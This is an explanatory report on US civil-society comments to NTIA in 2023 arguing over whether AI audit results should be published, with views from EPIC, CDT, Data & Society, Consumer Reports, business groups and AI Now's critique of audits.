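# The case for publishing AI audit results: civil-society comments to the US NTIA in 2023

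## What NTIA asked and who answered

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, asked the public how to hold the makers and users of AI systems accountable. Employers in the United States use these systems to sort job applicants, lenders to price loans, and public agencies to decide who receives benefits. The people subject to these decisions can seldom see how the systems work. In response, privacy, civil-rights and research groups demanded published audit results, independent auditors and a say for the people affected. An AI audit checks how a system functions against a claim, a standard or a contract.

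NTIA mainly works on broadband and radio spectrum. In AI policy it is an adviser, and it cannot order a company to commission an audit or publish one. In its notice in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official daily journal, NTIA described itself as the President's principal adviser on telecommunications and information policy and promised to use the comments to write a report.

The recommendations in a report of this kind depend on other bodies to take effect. The White House can write them into an executive order, a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission can adopt them under its existing powers, and Congress can turn them into law. Any of these bodies can also ignore them. NTIA (2023) did expect the comments to inform the Biden administration's work on a common federal approach to AI.

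### The 34 questions

NTIA built its request around what it called AI assurance, which means giving people outside a company reliable evidence that its system is "legal, effective, ethical, safe, and otherwise trustworthy". It compared this to the financial audit, which lets outsiders trust a business's accounts. The 34 questions covered the purposes of accountability, existing models for it, when in a system's life to examine it, records and transparency, barriers, and the role of government. Commenters could answer as many questions as they liked and had until 12 June.

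NTIA did not directly ask in any of its 34 questions whether audit results should be public, though some questions about other topics touched on the issue. In the background section, it noted without further discussion that audits may go to the public or to a limited readership, such as regulators.

Question 23 comes closest to addressing publication directly. In it, NTIA asked how to communicate audit results to "different stakeholders", whether reports should follow a standard form, and how to support translating results for affected people and communities. The wording implies that someone outside the company will learn something, but does not specify who or how much. NTIA also asked how to make an audit's scope and limits clear to outsiders (question 16) and what the public should expect from audits of systems that governments use (question 19).

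NTIA also asked what stops information from reaching outside examiners (question 21), what holds back independent audits (question 24), and whether trade secrets and nondisclosure agreements are obstacles (question 27). These questions concern auditors' access to information rather than the publication of their results, but the answers bear on both, because a company that invokes trade secrecy to refuse an auditor access can invoke it again to withhold a report.

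Question 2 is probably the most important. In it, NTIA asked whether audits are valuable mainly because outsiders come to trust a system or because the company changes how it works. A confidential report might be enough to change the company, since engineers can fix a fault that nobody else has heard about, but outsiders need something to base their trust on. A commenter's view of publication therefore depends a good deal on which answer they give. In question 3, NTIA listed possible goals for accountability, including adequate consultation with affected individuals and adequate means for them to contest a decision and obtain redress.

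### Who wrote in

Just after the deadline, NTIA announced roughly 1,447 comments. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) gives a later count of over 1,440 unique comments, with about 1,250 from individuals writing for themselves and about 175 from organisations or people writing in an institutional role. Of the 175, about 48% (roughly 84 comments) came from industry and its trade associations, about 37% (roughly 65) from nonprofit advocacy groups, and about 15% (roughly 26) from academic and other research organisations. A few elected and other government officials also commented.

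The total number of comments is a poor guide to the argument about audits. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), which NTIA wrote from the comments, about 47% of individual commenters were alarmed that developers were training generative AI on copyrighted works without consent, payment or credit. Others feared malicious use, or doubted the credibility of the people building AI and making policy for it. NTIA largely set copyright aside because other agencies were already handling it. Institutions made much of the detailed argument over audits. Industry was the largest bloc among them, although advocates and researchers together slightly outnumbered it. People chose to comment, so the percentages aren't the results of a vote or a survey. They show the size of each group but don't measure the strength of its arguments.

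Three of the groups that matter most to the case for publication filed comments. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy research and advocacy centre in Washington, submitted *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023). The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that works to advance civil rights and civil liberties in the digital age, submitted a long filing (2023) with separate chapters on workers and on generative AI. Data & Society, an independent nonprofit research institute that studies the social implications of data-centric technology and automation, submitted *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration’s Request for Comment* (2023). Goodman cites all three submissions.

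It is unconfirmed whether three other groups filed comments under their own names, so they should not be counted as commenters. They are the AI Now Institute, a research institute that studies the power of the technology industry; Accountable Tech, an advocacy group that campaigns for curbs on the largest technology companies; and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which defends constitutional and legal rights in courts, legislatures and communities. Goodman draws on AI Now and Accountable Tech through *Zero Trust AI Governance*, a framework that they wrote with EPIC and published in August 2023, about two months after the comment period closed. The framework is good evidence of what they wanted, but it is not a comment in the docket. AI Now's work also reached NTIA indirectly, because the Center for American Progress (2023), a Washington think tank, cited AI Now's report on the power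 of technology companies in its own filing.

The ACLU's documents are especially easy to confuse because it wrote to the government about AI more than once in this period. In August 2023, the ACLU (2023) sent Vice President Harris a letter about civil rights in a planned executive order. A coalition comment that the ACLU (2024) hosts on its website went to NTIA in March 2024, but it answered a different request, about AI models whose weights (the numerical parameters a model learns in training) anyone can download.

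The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 230 national organisations, filed comments on the last day (Leadership Conference, 2023). Researchers associated with Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy filed on the same day. Princeton CITP (2023) urged NTIA to seek several overlapping accountability mechanisms and not to rely on any single one.

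### What counts as an audit

NTIA acknowledged in its notice that people in this debate use the same words for different things. It found that "assessment" often means a company's review of its own system, while "audit" often means an external review, at one point in time, against accepted benchmarks. Data & Society proposed distinguishing the terms by what the reviewer examines instead of by who the reviewer is.

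Data & Society defines an audit as a study of how a system functions within its own parameters. Auditors may judge the system against the developer's claims, an independent standard, the terms of a contract, or ethical or scientific terms set by researchers. An impact assessment is a study of the system's consequences outside those parameters, for the people, communities or environment where it operates. Assessors judge those consequences against norms such as human rights or a community's expectations of fairness. Certification is an independent body's statement that a system has met criteria the body set in advance and made public.

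Suppose a program that screens job applicants passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women. US employment regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as a warning sign of disparate impact, a worse outcome for a legally protected group whether or not anyone intended it. Here the women's rate is 70% of the men's. If the vendor claimed that the program satisfies the rule, an auditor testing that claim would report that the program does not. Someone doing an impact assessment would also study what happens to the women the program rejects, and whether the employer should screen people with software at all. A certifier would compare the vendor's development process with a published list and grant or refuse the certificate.

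Data & Society thought certification, impact assessments and audits were each useful for a different purpose, but that none was sufficient. Certification makes purchasing smoother because a buyer can demand it in advance. A community that wants to contest a system needs an impact assessment. Audits, in its view, will always be "a largely technical exercise". NTIA took a broader view of audits. Its notice argued that the most useful audits and assessments go beyond technical questions to whether anyone meaningfully consulted the people affected and whether using the technology was a sound choice to begin with. If a law made audits public but defined them as narrowly as Data & Society did, readers would get test results but learn little about how the system affects people's lives. This is presumably why Data & Society also asked for public access to impact assessments.

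Audits also differ by the auditor's relation to the company. First-party audits are done by the company's own staff, second-party audits by a contractor it hires, and third-party audits by someone with no contract with it, such as an academic or a journalist. Data & Society distinguishes them partly by timing, with first-party audits at any point in development, second-party audits before deployment, and third-party audits by an independent researcher afterwards. Much of the industry uses "third party" more loosely for any outside firm, including one the company pays, so a promise of "third-party audits" may mean only that the company will hire an auditor.

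The auditor's position also affects what they can see and publish. NTIA distinguished "black box" audits, which outsiders run without the company's help, from "white box" audits, in which the company cooperates and gives substantial access to its models and processes. An outsider without a contract sees less but owns the findings and can publish them at some legal risk, for instance if gathering the data broke a website's terms of service. A contractor may see much more but then hand the report to the client. So the fight over mandatory disclosure is mainly about first- and second-party audits, where the company has the best evidence and decides whether to release it.

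### From full publication to none

There are roughly four things that a government could require a company to do with an audit report.

A policy could require the company to publish the whole report. California already has a similar rule for its pretrial services agencies, which must validate the risk-assessment tools they use and, as Goodman notes, make the validation studies public. The policy would still need to define "the whole report". Data & Society pointed out that a policy has to specify who gets the report, the supporting evidence and the procedural elements. A reader who has only the report cannot recheck the auditor's numbers.

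An audit rule could require only a public summary. Under New York City's Local Law 144, for example, employers that use automated hiring tools must obtain a bias audit and post a summary of the results. A summary is easier for job applicants to read, but it lets whoever writes the rules or the summary decide what to leave out.

Under regulator-only disclosure, the results go to a government agency that keeps them confidential. Several of the laws and bills that NTIA cited in its request require results to go to an official rather than the public. A District of Columbia bill would have required companies to share audits with the District's attorney general, and a Colorado law requires insurers to show their testing methods and results to the state's insurance division.

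Or the government could require no disclosure, which is the ordinary position of a company that audits its own system voluntarily.

These options can be combined, and the commenters Goodman cites favored different ones. The Certification Working Group wanted two channels, one for full accountability documents and one for a "thoughtful summary". Credo AI, which sells software for AI governance, suggested that the government consider technical disclosures to regulators and to developers who build on a model, but "not the general public". The AI Policy and Governance Working Group proposed a government registry from which anyone could request professional audit reports, and offered reporting to regulators as an alternative. The accounting firm PwC recommended that companies disclose any third-party assurance they had obtained, or say that no accountability work had taken place. Under such a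 rule, a company could disclose that an audit exists without publishing what the auditor found.

### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The idea of publication predated the groups' comments. In October 2022, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a guidance document with five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives to automated decisions. NTIA relied heavily on the Blueprint and took from it the broad scope of its request, which covers any automated system that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. That scope can include a simple scoring formula for benefit claims as well as a chatbot.

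The Blueprint's safety principle called for independent evaluation to confirm that a system is safe and effective, with the results made public "whenever possible". Its discrimination principle called for a plain-language algorithmic impact assessment, also to be made public "whenever possible", that included the results of tests for disparities between groups and the steps taken to reduce them.

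The Blueprint's phrase "whenever possible" can be read as a presumption in favour of disclosure. But the Blueprint is not law, so no official has the job of deciding when publication is possible, and a company that regards its test results as a trade secret can conclude that it is not.

Several commenters treated the Blueprint as a minimum and asked NTIA to help build on it. EPIC (2023) highlighted the Blueprint's recommendations on impact assessments, along with those in a voluntary risk-management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and recommended specific disclosures that companies developing or using AI should have to make. Data & Society went further than the Blueprint's "whenever possible". It argued that people could act on the Blueprint's rights only if developers had thoroughly tested their systems for known harms before deployment and documentation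 of the test results was publicly available.

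## Why the groups wanted audit results made public

Data & Society began by conceding that developers will always assess their own systems. A company that builds a hiring program decides which groups of applicants to compare, which errors to count and which uses to test, and any of these choices can make the program look better or worse. Data & Society asked whether developers alone should choose the measures, or whether the public could press them to test more thoroughly.

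The public can judge whether an AI system was tested adequately only if it can see the tests. Suppose a vendor tests its program on applicants for office jobs and then sells it to warehouses too. A warehouse applicant who hears only that the program "passed its audit" has no specific grounds to object. If she, or more likely a lawyer or journalist, can read the evaluation, they can see that the program wasn't tested on warehouse applicants. Data & Society made this point about developers who define the uses of their systems too narrowly. The argument supports publishing even inadequate evaluations, because they give outsiders grounds to contest whether the company tested enough before release.

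Data & Society also wanted the commitment to publish made at the outset. Otherwise, it warned, a company "may withhold assessments that cast it in a negative light". If ten vendors audit their programs and the three with bad results keep quiet, the public sees only the seven good audits. Readers could treat silence as a bad sign only if they knew that the silent companies had run an audit. The warning is a prediction, but existing practice gives it some support. *Comments of Consumer Reports* (Schwartz and Brookman, 2023), filed by a nonprofit that tests products and campaigns for consumers, says that some companies voluntarily assess their US operations but often keep the results private.

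Data & Society did not think a confidential report to a regulator would be enough. If the regulator deals only with developers, it may come to depend entirely on them to define and measure a system's effects, with no other figures to compare with theirs. If the report is public, a tenants' group or an academic can read it and tell the regulator what is missing.

### The environmental model

Data & Society took the environmental impact statement as its model. It said the National Environmental Policy Act requires an environmental assessment when, for example, a proposed development receives federal money or crosses state lines. Legislation requires that the resulting statement be published and that the public have a period to comment. People who live near a planned highway can therefore read about its likely effects and object while the plans can still change.

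Data & Society suggested that regulators could require an AI audit or impact assessment when a company evaluates a model's performance internally, or when it builds the model into a system for a specific use. It cared about timing because companies can do privacy impact assessments at any point before launch, and critics worry that the results come too late to affect the design.

The analogy is imperfect because commenters on a highway are trying to influence a federal agency's decision, and usually no such decision is pending when a private company launches a hiring program. A comment period therefore needs somebody with a duty to respond. Data & Society proposed putting a federal agency in charge. Developers would send it their documentation or a summary report, and it would require public consultation and make developers address harms that a design change could reduce. But the proposal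 is considerably weaker than the environmental model, because the agency would publish only "aspects of" the documentation, and Data & Society did not say which aspects.

### Why not just tell the regulator?

Consumer Reports made the most practical case against regulator-only disclosure. In its comment, Schwartz and Brookman counted eleven comprehensive state privacy laws, nine of which required some kind of risk assessment. All nine exempted the assessments from public inspection, and a company had to produce one only if a supervisory authority was investigating it. A regulator therefore needed a reason to suspect a company before it could see the risk assessment, even though the assessment was the document most likely to give it that reason.

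They argued that companies should at least send their assessments to the regulator continually. But they doubted that any regulator had enough staff to monitor them closely, and noted that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had fewer employees in 2023 than in 1979. If the assessments were public, readers could tell the agency what it had missed and bring their own legal claims.

Schwartz and Brookman expected few people to read the assessments and companies to play down the risks, but still concluded that "more documentation is probably better than nothing at all". That seems about right, because publication needs only a few competent and critical readers to work. Those readers will still see less than a well-funded regulator that can demand the underlying data, so publication is more convincing as an addition to regulatory oversight than as a replacement for it. Consumer Reports wanted both,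 and also asked for larger agency budgets.

### What each group would publish

Consumer Reports was the firmest in demanding that companies publish audit results. It suggested two versions, as in company filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission: a detailed one for regulators and other experts, and a short, clear one for everyone else. For risk assessments, it would allow only narrow exemptions for trade secrets.

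EPIC repeated a list that it had given the FTC in 2022. For every automated system that makes or informs decisions about individuals, a business would have to disclose:

1. the system's purpose and proposed use, including which decisions it makes or supports, whether it makes them alone, and research that demonstrates its benefits;
2. its capabilities, including those beyond its intended use, and when nobody should use it;
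3. its relative benefits and costs to the consumer;
4. its inputs and logic;
5. how the business collects and processes the data, what data the system generates, and whether anyone uses the outputs for other purposes;
6. yearly validation studies and audits of accuracy, bias and disparate impact;
7. a detailed policy on use and data management.

Audits are one of seven items EPIC wanted disclosed, and the other six help a reader interpret them. For example, an accuracy figure means little to someone who doesn't know what decision the system makes. EPIC did not say who should receive the disclosures, but it expected consumers and journalists to benefit from accountability mechanisms, which makes sense only if they can read the results. It wanted government agencies to disclose the same details every year, because taxpayers fund their systems and people cannot avoid the decisions those systems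 make.

EPIC also urged NTIA to focus on "disparate impact" and not just "bias", since some readers take bias to imply intent. An auditor might report no bias, meaning that nobody set out to discriminate, even though the system's results violate the Civil Rights Act or the Fair Housing Act. Published selection rates are far more useful to a rejected applicant preparing a claim than a statement that the program is unbiased.

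To show what lawmakers already required or proposed, EPIC compared five frameworks for assessing automated systems on 15 features. It marked nine, including bias testing and plans to reduce harm, as present in all five frameworks. Public disclosure and third-party testing were much rarer.

| Framework | Status | Whose systems | Public disclosure of the assessment | Third-party testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
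| Colorado Privacy Act | Enacted | Businesses | No | No |
| Washington State bill SB 5116 | Proposed | State public agencies | Yes | Yes |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 | Proposed | Companies | Parts of summary reports only | Yes |
| US Chief Information Officers Council tool | Optional draft | US federal agencies | No | Left blank |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool | Mandatory | Canadian government | Yes | Left blank |

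Only the Washington bill and the Canadian tool provided for publishing the assessment itself, and both covered governments' own systems. The strongest provision for private companies was partial disclosure of summaries, in a bill that Congress had not passed. No American framework in EPIC's table both had legal force and required publication. Lawmakers were much more willing to tell companies to test for bias than to let outsiders see the results.

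CDT's position was milder. In its filing, Adler, Jain and colleagues (2023) said companies must identify risks, disclose what they have done to reduce them, and evaluate whether those steps work. In the section on audits, they said only that disclosing the audits themselves "can also increase transparency". Most of that section is about who should conduct audits and against what standards. They regarded these questions as unsettled, which presumably made them slower to demand that everyone publish an audit.

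Their employment section is firmer, but it proposes a different audience for audit results. It relies on standards for hiring tools that CDT developed with civil-rights groups and published in December 2022. Under these standards, employers and vendors would audit a tool before deployment and every year afterwards. Workers would get a short disclosure, regulators would get audit summaries, and companies would keep detailed records in case an agency investigated. An applicant would not necessarily see any audit results, although CDT itself says discrimination claims fail because a rejected applicant often cannot find out whether software was involved, let alone how it treated comparable people. In their conclusion, Adler and colleagues went further, asking agencies to pursue rules, where their powers allow, under which companies would publish summaries of their impact assessments.

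The Leadership Conference asked for risk assessments, independent evaluation and civil-rights audits. It also wanted to bar companies from using consequential systems until they could show that the systems were safe and fair, and to give individuals enough explanation to judge whether a decision was fair and whether to challenge it. It did not ask for published audit reports, but it wanted the government to implement the Blueprint, which favours publication "whenever possible". The ACLU took part in the docket by co-signing this comment. Accountable Tech's framework came too late to count here. Not all civil-society groups asked NTIA for published audits.

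### Does publicity change what companies do?

The best-known evidence comes from facial analysis. The researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial products that classify people's gender from photographs, including products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) recounts that they found severe disparities in accuracy between demographic groups.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini then studied whether publicly naming the companies had made a difference. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), which CDT cites, they found smaller disparities at the companies that had faced a public audit than at those that had not. *Saving Face* (2020), a study of the ethics of auditing facial recognition, found the same pattern on CelebSET, a set of test images. Amazon and Microsoft both had their smallest disparities in gender classification, the task on which outsiders had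 publicly audited them. Both companies had released updated products after the audit results came out.

This is decent evidence that companies fix a fault when someone names them for it. But *Saving Face* raises the possibility that they improve only on the tasks that outsiders audit. Nobody assigned companies to public audits at random, so the named companies may have differed from the others in ways that would have led them to improve anyway. The auditors were also outsiders, so the results may not apply to reports that companies pay for and must publish.

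Neither study compared public naming with a confidential report of the same findings, which is the most important gap for the argument about regulators. Twitter's image-cropping tool shows why the effects of the two are hard to separate. Outside researchers and Twitter's own team both confirmed that the tool was more likely to highlight white faces, and the company acknowledged this publicly and stopped using it for most image previews. Publicity may have forced the change, or the internal finding may have been enough. *Can AI be Auditable?* also points out that most AI audits are internal, so when a confidential audit leads to a repair, outsiders may never hear of it.

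### The objections

Four business and market-oriented groups raised points relevant to publishing audit results, mostly objections to mandates, costs and the exposure of proprietary information. None of them asked NTIA to keep the results secret.

SIIA (2023), the trade association for the software and digital information industries, wanted transparency "in a manner that protects trade secrets and other intellectual property". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), a business lobby, said companies would probably treat much of the information about a generative model, such as its data sources and weights, as proprietary. These concerns justify redacting a report but are weak reasons to withhold all of it, since a table of error rates by race and sex does not reveal a model's weights. EPIC's demand for a system's "inputs and logic" is harder to meet without exposing proprietary information, and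 a summary may be the most a company can realistically publish. SIIA also endorsed a US–EU definition of accountability that includes an obligation "to disclose the results in a transparent manner", which is hard to reconcile with total secrecy.

SIIA listed security among the interests that agencies should balance. Security matters far more for an audit that records exactly how to defeat a chatbot's safeguards than for an audit of a formula that calculates benefits. It makes sense to disclose those instructions only to regulators, at least until the company has fixed the fault. The public can still learn that the auditors found a serious weakness and whether the company fixed it.

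Publication could also make tests easier to game, since a developer who has the exact test images can tune a product to them. Auditors can address this by keeping the test items private while publishing the method and scores.

Some critics doubted that audits could give consistent answers. In *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, written for the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, Chilson and Rinehart (2023) cited a study in which 73 research teams tested whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The teams used the same survey data, but their estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones.

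The Center for Data Innovation (2023), a technology-policy think tank, made the related point that two programs can both work without error and still help very different people. It imagined two housing authorities. One uses software to minimise the number of families who face eviction. The other gives the family at greatest risk as much help as possible, then moves to the next until the money runs out.

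These are strong arguments against trusting a single pass mark, but they support publishing audits more fully. If competent analysts can reach opposite conclusions from the same data, readers need to see the choices behind an audit, which a bare summary would hide. Data & Society's original worry about who picks the measures was the same.

Publicity can also lead officials to abandon a useful system. In 2018, Boston's public schools proposed a new algorithm-generated schedule that would have saved $5 million and distributed desirable start times more equally among racial groups. The district dropped it after parents protested. The Center for Data Innovation blamed the sudden disruption to families more than the algorithm. It concluded that communities may reject even beneficial systems if officials don't explain why they are using them or give people enough recourse. This is an argument for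 publishing audit results with a good explanation rather than as raw figures without comment.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that audits and assessments can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which may be too much for start-ups. Chilson and Rinehart feared that extensive disclosure rules would divert money from improving products and encourage "box-checking". Consumer Reports agreed that the costs would be significant, and wanted to concentrate the spending on riskier systems. But most of the expense comes from doing the audit, and publishing the results adds little. Cost is therefore a reason to require fewer audits, but not much of a reason to keep them confidential.

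Chilson and Rinehart preferred audits that companies adopt voluntarily in response to customer demand, but they accepted that markets can neglect harm to people who are not customers. Job applicants are in this position because the vendor's customer is the employer. The Chamber argued that reputational risk already gives companies a strong incentive to avoid harm, but harm damages a company's reputation only if people find out about it.

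CDT raised its own constitutional objection, about online speech. Florida and Texas had passed social media laws with transparency requirements, and Adler and colleagues worried that state officials could use such mandates to push platforms towards particular decisions about users' posts. This objection is weak against publishing a lender's approval rates, but it may apply to some generative AI, since CDT thought that regulating what those systems produce would raise free-speech problems. Giving the reports only to regulators would not help, because the officials CDT was worried about would still receive them. A narrow, uniform format for public reports seems safer.

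The best argument for confidentiality is probably that it encourages candour, though the business groups did not press this point. A company that expects journalists to read its audit may choose a lenient auditor, narrow the scope or discourage engineers from writing things down. The Chamber came close to this argument when it proposed a legal defence for companies that test themselves for disparities and act on what they find, which suggests some concern that self-testing can create legal risk. Redacting the damaging results doesn't solve the problem, because the public needs to see them. Disclosing audits to regulators alone solves part of the problem, but a regulator can still take the company to court.

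A workable compromise would keep early internal testing confidential but require companies to publish a later audit. The rule would specify the tests for that audit so that companies could not pick easier ones. If a rule does not specify what a report must contain, a company can publish one that reveals very little. Google released the results of a voluntary civil-rights audit in 2023, and Schwartz and Brookman noted that civil-rights advocates criticised it as performative and light on detail.

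## Who should audit, and how affected people get a say

Even if a rule prescribes the tests, the company may choose who runs them. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to test leniently and understate bad results. Publishing the report doesn't fix this, because readers learn only what the auditor looked for and chose to report. The groups mostly agreed on this problem but proposed different remedies.

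### Why independence is hard

Adler and colleagues, writing for CDT, considered several possible auditors: developers themselves, independent researchers and advocacy groups, users who report faults they come across, and professional audit firms. They said it is hard to find one that has independence, expertise, access and money.

The people who understand a system best often work for the company that built it, or did until recently. Audit firms are formally independent, but CDT warned that companies may avoid firms that audit rigorously and prefer those that do "more superficial exercises". This can happen without corruption. Suppose two firms bid to audit a hiring program. One wants three months to study past applicants' records, while the other offers to review the vendor's own test results in two weeks. If vendors keep choosing the second firm, the first will have to relax its methods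 or find other work.

Academics and advocacy groups don't depend on fees from the company they audit. But they often lack the resources for a rigorous audit, and Adler and colleagues expected this shortage to get worse as AI systems spread. These outside auditors also have less access than auditors who work with the company, and they can't make it fix a fault. However, auditors who work with the company may end up examining only what the developers flag as a concern.

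Data & Society argued that a formally independent auditor may still depend on a good reputation with the industry, or with regulators friendly to it, and may soften an evaluation to protect that reputation. If so, banning direct payments from the company being audited wouldn't be enough to keep auditors independent.

### Three remedies

CDT suggested giving audit firms access to sensitive business information and having independent experts contribute to the audit and check its rigour. This deals well with the shortage of expertise. It does less to make auditors financially independent, since CDT didn't say who would choose or pay the experts, and the company could presumably keep choosing the firm.

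EPIC wanted an auditing standard that requires independent, third-party investigations and reports. It also asked the government to fund independent auditors and technologists, who would help with enforcement and proactively audit systems used by public agencies and by small and medium-sized businesses. This would help small companies that can't afford an audit. But the proactive audits, as EPIC described them, would not cover the largest companies, which have the most power over the auditors they hire.

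Data & Society proposed "alternate funding", pooled resources or some other new mechanism to protect auditors' independence, but didn't work out the details. In one version, every developer would pay into a common fund, and a public body would assign auditors and pay them from it. That seems the most direct answer to the problem CDT described, because an auditor would gain nothing by being lenient to please the company. It would work only if the law also gave the assigned auditor access to the system.

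An independent auditor also has to check the right thing. EPIC cited the legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman, who argues that companies turn vague privacy rules into paperwork that protects them from liability. An honest auditor could confirm that a company completed every step of its bias review even though its program discriminates. EPIC therefore wanted the standard to rest on the substance of anti-discrimination law. It was also wary of quality certificates because consumers may take one to mean that a system is free of risk, although AI systems change often and can behave unexpectedly.

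### How much difference is too much?

CDT argued that auditors should apply standards rather than write them, because standards often contain value judgments. A standard for bias, for instance, may have to specify how much a system's performance can vary by race or gender before the system counts as biased.

Suppose the vendor of the screening program described earlier improves it, so that it now passes 41 of every 100 women and still passes 50 of every 100 men. The women's rate is 82% of the men's, which meets the four-fifths rule of thumb but would fail a 90% threshold. Two auditors could agree on every number and still reach opposite verdicts, because they disagree about whether it is tolerable for the program to pass nine fewer women than men out of every 100 of each. Someone also has to decide whether to compare selection rates or how often the program rejects qualified men and qualified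 women.

Princeton CITP pointed to finance, where one body sets the audit guidelines and an independent certified firm applies them. This stops auditors from setting their own guidelines, but it doesn't settle who sits on the body that sets them. CDT wanted an open process that included the people affected. It suggested building on the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk-management framework, which the institute planned to adapt to particular settings such as employment. Data & Society went further, saying that the public, and historically marginalised communities in particular, "must be active participants" in developing both the measures and the methods of redress.

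Neither CDT nor Data & Society fully explained how affected people would take part. A tenants' group may have nobody free to attend a weekday meeting about a standard, whereas a trade association can send staff to every one. CDT didn't propose paying people to participate. Data & Society asked for federal support for research into how to run assessments "in a participatory manner", which suggests the method was still unsettled.

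### What affected people would need

Besides helping to set the measures, affected people need notice that an AI system was involved, an explanation of the decision, and redress if the decision was wrong. A law can grant any one of these without the others.

CDT treated lack of notice as the first obstacle. A benefits recipient may be told only that her monthly payment is going down, not that software calculated the new amount. Notice sometimes has to come before the decision, because a disabled applicant who doesn't know how a game-like test will score her can't judge whether to ask for an accommodation.

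The Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires a lender that turns someone down to give written reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them, within thirty days. Adler and colleagues found almost no comparable duties for automated hiring tools.

CDT's filing described a case in Idaho in which people could appeal a decision but couldn't see how the state had reached it. In 2011 Idaho adopted a digital tool to set care budgets for disabled people on Medicaid, the public health-insurance programme for people with low incomes. An assessor scored how much help each person needed with tasks such as eating and dressing, and the tool turned the scores into a budget. People whose budgets fell faced long and difficult appeals, and the state would not give them the assessment form or its full results. At trial, the judge found that the tool rested on a small, unrepresentative data set. Idaho also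 had no process for auditing whether the budgets met people's needs.

Redress also requires a rule to enforce. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *NTIA Request for Comment* (2023), from a policy research group, argues that accountability measures will have "no meaningful impact" without clear legal standards and enforceable remedies.

### The rejected applicant

CDT's account of job applicants shows how much information a person can lack. An applicant submits her résumé, perhaps records a video interview, and is rejected. To bring a discrimination claim, she generally must first make a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to require an answer from the employer. She could offer direct evidence that the employer intended to discriminate, or show that she belongs to a protected group, applied for a job for which she was eligible, and was rejected when similarly situated people outside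 the group were not.

She probably can't do either. She may not know that the employer used software, and she never sees how it treated the other applicants. Finding out takes time, lawyers and technical help, and meanwhile she still needs a job. The employer can say it relied on the vendor's claims about bias testing, and the vendor can say the employer relied too heavily on the tool. Government enforcement can be slow too. Adler and colleagues noted that in 2018 federal housing officials began investigating how Meta targeted housing advertisements, and that the case wasn't settled until 2022.

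Now suppose the vendor had to publish an audit showing that the original program passed 50% of men and 35% of women. Her lawyer would have evidence of disparate impact. Federal guidelines require an employer whose hiring procedure has such an impact to validate it, by checking that it measures important characteristics of the job. The lawyer could ask for that validation study and look for other women the program had rejected.

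The audit still wouldn't tell her whether this employer used the program, whether the program or a recruiter turned her down, or how men with her qualifications fared. If the vendor pooled results from fifty employers, the rates at this one could be quite different. An audit that covered only race and sex would be of little use to an applicant who suspected disability discrimination. The federal guidelines, now nearly fifty years old, have a similar gap because they predate the Americans with Disabilities Act. Publishing the audit also wouldn't require the employer to reconsider her.

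The audit is probably more useful to a lawyer building a case for many applicants than to one applicant deciding whether to sue. CDT's hiring standards would fill some of the gaps. Employers and vendors would have to give workers short notices and produce objective evidence that a tool directly measures someone's ability to do the essential parts of the job, not just that its results correlate with that ability. They would also have to consider alternative selection methods for people the tool might disadvantage.

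### AI Now's dissent

The AI Now Institute doubted that better auditors would solve the problem. It set out its critique in *2023 Landscape: Confronting Tech Power*, a report by Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West published in April 2023, before the groups filed their comments.

Part of the critique is about who gains from audits. Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and IBM had all launched their own widely publicised auditing tools. In 2022 a vice president of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told a House hearing that prescriptive regulation was premature and that business supported voluntary frameworks. AI Now argued that large companies can treat audits as a cost of doing business without changing their business models. Where the law doesn't define harm clearly, the company or its auditor can also limit the audit to the issues that threaten the company least.

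AI Now also objected that rules giving researchers access to company data assume there are plenty of researchers with the time and money to use it, which it said was far from true. A company can still limit the research by disputing who counts as a researcher, calling a request too burdensome, or reviewing the findings before publication and claiming they contain trade secrets. In 2021 Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were investigating political advertisements and misinformation on Facebook.

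Bringing in affected communities could make this worse. AI Now warned that participation "risks being conflated with democratic control". A company might ask tenants to give up two evenings for meetings, then launch the same product and say in its audit report that it had consulted them.

The most fundamental objection is that audits can take the place of bans. AI Now quoted the researchers Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, who ask about a system that performs its task perfectly, "would it be just?" A facial recognition system that identified people of every race equally well could pass a bias audit, but someone who opposes police use of facial recognition in public would still want it banned.

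AI Now saw value in some audits. It credited audits by journalists and independent researchers with galvanising campaigns against AI harms. It saw more promise in "governance audits", in which a company documents how it designs, manages and oversees its systems, particularly if the public can read the results. It also contrasted broad audits with narrower inspections, in which a regulator has a clear legal standard to test against. For example, Australia's competition regulator examined the algorithms of the travel site Trivago.

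The filings from CDT and Data & Society contain some replies to AI Now, though they weren't written for that purpose. CDT treated audits as one of four tools, alongside transparency, legal liability and government purchasing rules. It also supported a federal privacy bill that would largely limit the collection of sensitive data to what a requested service strictly needs. That would restrict what companies may do, rather than only setting what they must document. Schwartz and Brookman likewise called accountability mechanisms "one prong" of a wider approach to regulation.

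Data & Society made nearly the opposite argument to AI Now's about participation. It expected industry to capture the process if people had no way to describe the harms they had experienced. It also wanted public funding for research into whether a technology is appropriate in the first place, a question close to the one AI Now accused auditors of neglecting.

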